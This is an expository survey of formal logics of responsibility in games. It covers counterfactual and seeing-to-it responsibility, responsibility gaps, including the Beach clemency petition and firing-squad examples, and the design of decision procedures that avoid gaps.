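Indirect Responsibility replaces a simpler rule, which would make agents responsible for every consequence of what they see to but fails because of the negative condition. If Nora sees to it that the bed stays dry, it follows that the bed is either dry or wet, but she does not see to that, since it was never in doubt. Suppose instead that Nora leaves the valve shut, knowing that the plants will wilt if the bed stays dry. By Indirect Responsibility, she either sees to the wilting or knew beforehand that the plants would wilt anyway. The model does not represent aims, so it treats a foreseen side effect the same way as an intended result.

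Independence of Agency reflects the fact that agents choose simultaneously and freely. Suppose that one agent has an action that she knows will guarantee ψ, and another has an action that she knows will guarantee ¬ψ. They could take these actions together, and since every action profile in the model must have an outcome, ψ would be both true and false in that outcome. So at most one of them can have such an action. In the river with a threshold of 80, for example, A can guarantee that the fish die, so B cannot guarantee that they live. The principle applies only to different agents, because a single agent may have one action that guarantees ψ and another that guarantees ¬ψ, though she cannot take both at once.

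### Soundness and completeness

A system is sound if every formula derivable in it is true at every play of every game, and complete if every formula true at every play of every game is derivable in it. Naumov and Tao prove that the system is both. To prove soundness, one checks each axiom and rule, mostly by arguments like those above. Completeness means that the system is missing no law about *ex ante* knowledge and seeing-to-it in strategic games.

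To prove completeness, Naumov and Tao construct a single game, the canonical game, in which every formula that is not derivable fails at some play. Its outcomes are maximal consistent sets of formulas. Each set fully describes a possible situation, containing either φ or ¬φ for every formula φ, without contradiction. The same sets serve as initial states and as actions.

An agent acts by voting for an outcome, which amounts to a request to be responsible for whatever she is responsible for in that outcome. She may vote only for outcomes in which her *ex ante* knowledge is the same as in the initial state. The result of the game must preserve everyone's *ex ante* knowledge from the initial state, and in it each agent must see to everything she sees to in the outcome she voted for. Independence of Agency ensures that votes by different agents never conflict, so at least one such result always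 exists.

In Naumov and Tao's earlier logic of blameworthiness, agents voted for single formulas, which was enough because counterfactual responsibility requires only an action that prevents one particular statement from being true. For seeing-to-it, an agent's vote has to cover everything she sees to, because her action and information together determine all of it.

The main step is to show that a formula is true at a play of this game exactly when it belongs to the play's outcome. If φ is not derivable, then some maximal consistent set contains ¬φ. Let that set be both the initial state and the outcome, and let every agent vote for it. This is a legitimate play, and φ is false at it.

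### When agents take turns

Theorem 1 depends on everyone acting once and at the same time. In sequential games, where agents move in turn, neither form of responsibility is definable through the other. Cui and Naumov (2024) proved this in *Responsibility in Infinite Games* for games that may go on forever. In one of their examples, a couple take turns either eating their last chocolate or passing. In these games, an agent sees to a statement by making the move that guarantees the statement will be true.

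Cui and Naumov use a game to show that ST is not definable through CF there. Agent a may make p false on the first move. If a declines, a and b take turns, and on each turn the agent may end the game with p true or continue. Whenever p comes true, a is counterfactually responsible, because a could have prevented it, but b is not. Counterfactual responsibility is therefore the same whoever ends the game, but only the agent who ends it sees to p. For finite games, Cui and Naumov show that the equivalence in Theorem 1 fails, but they leave open whether another formula could define CF through ST.

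Shi answered the corresponding question for a stricter notion of seeing-to-it, which also requires that the agent could guarantee the result from the start and never lost that ability. The counterexample has three agents and four outcomes. To illustrate it, suppose an editor sends a manuscript to either Ann or Carl, who then accepts or rejects it. Let p be "the manuscript is accepted".

| | Accepts | Rejects |
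|---|---|---|
| Ann receives it | p | not p |
| Carl receives it | p | not p |

If Ann receives the manuscript and accepts it, she is counterfactually responsible for p because she could have rejected it, but if Carl accepts it, she is not responsible because she had no decision to make. Any formula that defines CF_Ann p must therefore be true in the top left outcome and in no other.

Formulas built from ST cannot do so. At the start, nobody can guarantee acceptance or rejection, because the editor does not make the final decision and neither Ann nor Carl can be sure of receiving the manuscript. So nobody ever sees to p or to ¬p. Nobody sees to a statement that is true in every outcome or in none, either. Formulas built from p with "not", "and" and ST can therefore pick out only four sets of outcomes: the two acceptances, the two rejections, all four outcomes, and none. Shi's method, listing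 the sets that formulas can pick out, comes from Knight's *Truth Set Algebra* (2022). The example also shows why the old equivalence fails. Ann can prevent acceptance once the manuscript reaches her, but she never sees to a rejection in Shi's sense, so she has nothing to refrain from.

To prove the opposite direction, that ST cannot be defined through CF, Shi and Naumov need a different game for each candidate definition. Agents a and b take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, with a moving first, and p is false only if a stops on the first move or nobody stops before the end. If b stops on the second move, b has made p certain, and if a stops on the third, a has made it certain. If the game is long enough, a formula with a given number of CF operators has the same truth value in both of these outcomes, but ST_a p is true only in the one where a stopped.

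Not all the axioms carry over either. Introspection of Responsibility fails in Shi and Naumov's setting. An agent may see to φ without seeing to it that she sees to φ, because someone who moved before her could have settled whether φ holds.

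## Outcomes for which no one is responsible

A lone executioner who shoots a prisoner is responsible for the death in both senses, because he knows that his shot will kill and that the prisoner will live if he does not fire. In a full firing squad, each member is responsible only in the seeing-to-it sense, and issuing blanks at random removes even that responsibility. A 1947 US Army procedure, which Naumov and Tao quote in their 2021 paper, requires an officer to have eight rifles loaded, one to three of them with blanks, and to place them in the rack at random. Each man can tell from the recoil whether he had a blank, but only after firing, so no one is responsible for the death in either sense.

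This is a responsibility gap, which occurs when a statement is true but could have been false, and no agent is responsible for it. The 2021 paper describes the case but does not use the term or prove anything about gaps. A gap always concerns a particular statement. Here it concerns the prisoner's death, for which no one is responsible, although each man is responsible in both senses for having fired at the prisoner.

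Responsibility gaps can arise without hidden facts or chance. Naumov and Tao do not discuss the following game, but their definitions determine who, if anyone, is responsible for its outcome. Ivy and Max each choose heads or tails at the same time, and p is the statement that their choices match.

| | Max chooses heads | Max chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ivy chooses heads | p | not p |
| Ivy chooses tails | not p | p |

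Suppose both choose heads. Ivy could have done nothing that was certain to prevent a match, because Max could have chosen either side, so she is not counterfactually responsible for p. She has not seen to p either, because her choice did not guarantee a match. The same is true of Max. If their choices differ, no one is responsible for the mismatch, for the same reasons, so every play of this game has a gap.

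### Holding the group responsible

A natural reply is that Ivy and Max are responsible together. Naumov and Tao defined this kind of responsibility in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*. A group is blamable for φ if φ is true and its members had a joint action (one action for each member) that makes φ false in every play in which they take it. The whole firing squad is blamable for the death, because the prisoner would have lived if all had held their fire. No smaller group is blamable, because one remaining shooter may be enough to kill him. Ivy and Max are blamable for the match, because together they could have chosen different sides.

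Under this definition, any group that contains a blamable group is also blamable, even if the extra members had nothing to do with the outcome. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which is to blame only minimal groups, those that contain no smaller group that could have prevented the outcome. In the salsa team that failed to compete, the minimal groups are Alice with Bob, Alice with Chuck, and Alice with Dan.

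A gap remains even for the group of all agents if no joint action rules out the outcome. Suppose a frost may kill the plants in a greenhouse whatever the gardeners do. If the plants die, no group of gardeners is blamable. This seems right if the gardeners were powerless, but the verdict is the same if covering the plants would have cut the risk from 90% to 1%.

Naumov and Tao have not defined seeing-to-it responsibility for groups. In the conclusion of their 2023 article, they explain that a faithful definition must require some coordination and sharing of information. If Bob, Chuck and Dan are all absent, the salsa team cannot compete. If the three spent the morning talking together when they should have been leaving for the competition, they see to this as a group. This is less clear if each stayed away without knowing about the others.

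Coordination seems just as relevant to what a group could have done. If Ivy and Max are strangers in separate rooms, they cannot agree on different sides, yet they are still to blame as a pair under the 2018 definition. Shi and Naumov mention the general worry that people who lack common knowledge, a shared goal or communication may not form a single subject of responsibility.

### When agents move in turn

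Shi looked for responsible individuals in sequential games instead. In these games, one agent moves at each branching point of a finite tree, knowing all the earlier moves. An agent is counterfactually responsible for φ if φ comes true and, at some point, she had a strategy that would have guaranteed ¬φ. For seeing-to-it responsibility, Shi requires that the agent could guarantee φ from the start, never lost that ability, and made the move that removed the last possibility of ¬φ.

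Shi's example of a doctor shows why making the decisive move is not enough for seeing-to-it responsibility. The doctor has a treatment that is certain to work, but she leaves a dangerously ill patient unattended for six days and treats him on the seventh. She deserves no credit for seeing to his cure, because he might have died while she waited.

The main example is a real petition for clemency. In 1984, a Montana court sentenced Barry Beach to 100 years without parole for killing 17-year-old Kim Nees. In 2014, his lawyer petitioned for his release. The state's clemency board could deny the petition, which would end the matter, or recommend it to the governor, who could then grant or refuse it.

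| Moves | Result | Counterfactually responsible for the result | Sees to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board denies | Beach stays in prison | no one | Board |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses | Beach stays in prison | Governor | Governor |
| Board recommends, Governor grants | Beach goes free | Board and Governor | no one |

In this game, someone is responsible for every outcome. But in December 2014, legislators introduced a bill that would let the Governor grant clemency whatever the Board decided. The game now begins with the Legislature, which can pass the bill or reject it. Suppose it rejects the bill and the Board denies the petition. No one ever had a strategy that guaranteed Beach's release, so no one is counterfactually responsible for his staying in prison. No one has seen to it either. The Board removed his last chance, but it could not have guaranteed this result from the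 start, because the Legislature might have passed the bill and the Governor might have freed him. This outcome therefore leaves a responsibility gap. In reality, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.

This gap depends on where the game tree begins. When the Board denies the petition, it has the same options and knowledge whether or not the game includes the Legislature's earlier move, yet it is responsible only in the shorter game. Shi and Naumov acknowledge that their model does not suit interactions without a natural starting point. Dropping the requirements that an agent have an ability from the start and keep it would remove all such gaps, because exactly one agent always removes the last alternative, but it would also give the doctor credit for the cure.

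### Gaps, and gaps about gaps

Shi and Naumov prove that sequential games with two agents have no responsibility gaps. Their proof uses the fact that at every point in such a game, either one agent can guarantee φ or the other can guarantee ¬φ. Suppose φ comes true, and let b be the agent who removed the last possibility of ¬φ. If b could guarantee φ at every point in the game, b is responsible for seeing to it that φ. If at some point b could not, the other agent could have guaranteed ¬φ then and is counterfactually responsible.

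In the two-agent matching game, no one is responsible for the outcome of any play, but only because the agents choose at the same time. If Max sees Ivy's choice before making his own, he can ensure a match or a mismatch, and he is responsible in both senses for whichever occurs. The proof does not extend to three agents, because preventing φ may require two of them to act together.

When there is a gap, someone may still be responsible for it. In the Beach case, the Legislature could have prevented the gap by passing the bill, and the Board could have prevented it by recommending clemency. Both are therefore counterfactually responsible for the fact that no one is responsible for Beach's imprisonment. If no one is responsible for a gap, there is a second-order gap, and so on. Shi and Naumov show that there are games with gaps of any given order, but in each game the gaps disappear by order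 |Ω| − 1, where |Ω| is the number of outcomes.

Each step up in order removes at least one outcome from the gap. In any play that ends outside the gap, some agent makes the move that puts the gap out of reach. Had this agent moved differently, the game could still have ended in the gap, and the agent would have been counterfactually responsible for that outcome, which is therefore not part of the next gap. Since φ is false in at least one outcome, the gap starts with at most |Ω| − 1 outcomes, so it is empty after |Ω| − 1 steps.

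Jiang and Naumov found a much lower limit for procedures in which n agents each act once, in a fixed order. In these procedures, the gap of order n is always empty. In their example, three factories, A, B and C, decide in that order. Each has 20 kilograms of pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish in the river beside them. Jiang and Naumov consider only counterfactual responsibility.

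| Who dumps | Who is responsible | For what |
|---|---|---|
| only C | C | the deaths |
| B, but not A | B | no one's being responsible for the deaths |
| A | A | no one's being responsible for that gap |

If A dumps, it is odd to hold A responsible only at the third order, since A's load was enough to kill the fish. Seeing-to-it responsibility applies more directly. From the start, each factory could guarantee the deaths, and the first one to dump removes the fish's last chance of survival and therefore sees to the deaths in Shi's sense. If both forms of responsibility count, there is no gap here.

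### Whether responsibility for a gap fills it

In the Beach case, no one is responsible for Beach's imprisonment, even when both forms of responsibility count. The Legislature is responsible for this gap, but it could not have ensured his release, because the Governor might have refused. The theory also treats the Board, which denied the petition, in the same way as the Legislature, which merely left the rules unchanged. An agent can avoid a gap, and so escape responsibility for it, by making sure that someone else will be responsible for the harm, but this need not make the harm any less likely.

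The idea works better for people whose job is to assign tasks, because being responsible for a gap is then a recognisable failure to do that job. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that no one reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible reviewer. If the chair fell ill and had no replacement, there is a second-order gap.

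Shi and Naumov see another use for higher-order responsibility when the responsible agent is not a proper subject of blame, such as a young child, an animal or an autonomous machine. They treat anything that has agency and can affect the outcome as an agent, whether or not blaming it makes sense. When blame does not make sense, one can ask whether a guardian, owner or designer is responsible for the agent's being responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025) note in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that many writers use "responsibility gap" for this lack of moral agency, rather than for a gap that results from how a group makes its decisions.

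This kind of responsibility is not always a fault. If the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Board is counterfactually responsible for the Governor's responsibility, because it could have denied the petition. But recommending clemency was the only way the Board could help Beach.

### When agents cannot see earlier moves

Shi and Naumov's results depend on everyone knowing the earlier moves. They turn the matching game into a tree by letting one player choose just before the other, who does not learn what the first chose. As before, no one is responsible for a match, so the gap contains every outcome in which the choices match. Being responsible for the gap would therefore mean being responsible for the match, and no one is. The same holds at every higher order, so the gap never disappears, even with two agents.

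It is also unclear how to define seeing-to-it responsibility in such trees. Suppose Ivy chooses before Max, both choose heads, and the statement is "at least one of them chose heads". In the strategic game, both see to it, because each choice guarantees that the statement is true, but in the tree only Ivy does, because the statement can no longer be false after her move. To make Max responsible as well, Shi and Naumov consider a condition that depends on what he knows. It requires that, as far as he can tell, the statement could still turn out false, and that his move guarantees its truth in every situation he considers possible.

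Shi and Naumov then test this condition on someone who finds a motionless insect and sprays it, unable to tell whether it is asleep or already dead. If it was already dead, the condition still makes the person responsible for its death, which they find counterintuitive. They could require that the move actually remove an alternative, but then Max is no longer responsible. The two trees are identical except for the names of the actions, so no definition that uses only the tree can make Max responsible without also making the person with the spray responsible. They conclude that no proper definition of this kind exists, and suggest changing the trees, for instance by letting events such as the insect's death occur in the middle of a game.

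Their conclusion depends on accepting both verdicts. Under Naumov and Tao's definition for strategic games, the person with the spray is responsible, just as someone is responsible for shooting a victim who, unknown to the shooter, was about to die anyway. Anyone who accepts that verdict can keep the knowledge-based condition. The more specific statement "the spray killed the insect" is false if the insect was already dead, so no one is responsible for that.

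### Designing procedures without gaps

If gaps are undesirable, one can try to design procedures that avoid them. Naumov and Tao's 2025 paper considers yes-or-no decisions made in one or more steps and counts only counterfactual responsibility. If everyone knows the earlier moves, a procedure has no gap for either answer exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path reaches a point where some agent can guarantee whichever answer they choose.

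A dean who may either decide a question or pass it to a committee is such a dictator, and remains responsible for whatever the committee decides. By contrast, launching American Minuteman II missiles requires the President to give an order and two officers to turn their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have stopped it. If the President gives no order, no one is counterfactually responsible for the lack of a launch, because no one could have guaranteed a launch. The result does not extend to decisions with three possible answers, where a procedure can avoid gaps without a dictator.

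Changing the order of decisions can also close a gap. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe a salsa team that must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose a red, white or blue costume. If they choose independently and no man matches Ann, no one is responsible. If Ann chooses first, both men are responsible, because each could have matched her. If she chooses last, she alone is responsible. No order closes the gap in the two-agent clemency procedure, where Board and Governor must both agree to a release. Whoever decides first can block the release, and then no one is counterfactually responsible.

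A procedure has no gap if, for every harmful combination of actions, there is an agent with an alternative that prevents the harm for every choice the later agents might make. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking this is Π₃-complete when a logical formula describes the procedure, which means that it is as hard as any problem with this "for every, there is, for every" structure. Deciding whether the gap of order d is empty is Π₂d₊₁-complete, so each further order adds one more "there is" and one more "for every".

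Jiang and Naumov also want to avoid having several agents responsible for the same harm, since each may then blame the others. Mohsen and Naumov instead look for procedures in which at least k agents are counterfactually responsible for every harmful outcome, so that each can guard against the others' mistakes. The designer may change who makes each move, but not the moves themselves. Whenever such an arrangement exists, k agents are enough, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, given the full graph of possible moves.

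Their construction gives each point in the procedure a number. Harmful outcomes get 0, no move lowers the number by more than one, and at every decision point at least one move does not lower it. If the procedure starts at k or higher, it must pass through every number from k down to 1 before any harm occurs. Each agent from 1 to k controls the points with that agent's number. Any one of them can prevent the harm alone by never lowering the number at those points, so all k are responsible if it happens.

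Mohsen and Naumov also ask whether counting seeing-to-it responsibility would help. They use the simpler definition, under which an agent sees to a harm by removing the last chance of avoiding it. Only one agent can do this on any path, so counting it adds at most one responsible agent. They argue that counting this responsibility cannot raise the number of responsible agents that the best arrangement guarantees. But it can close a gap without changing who controls which decision.
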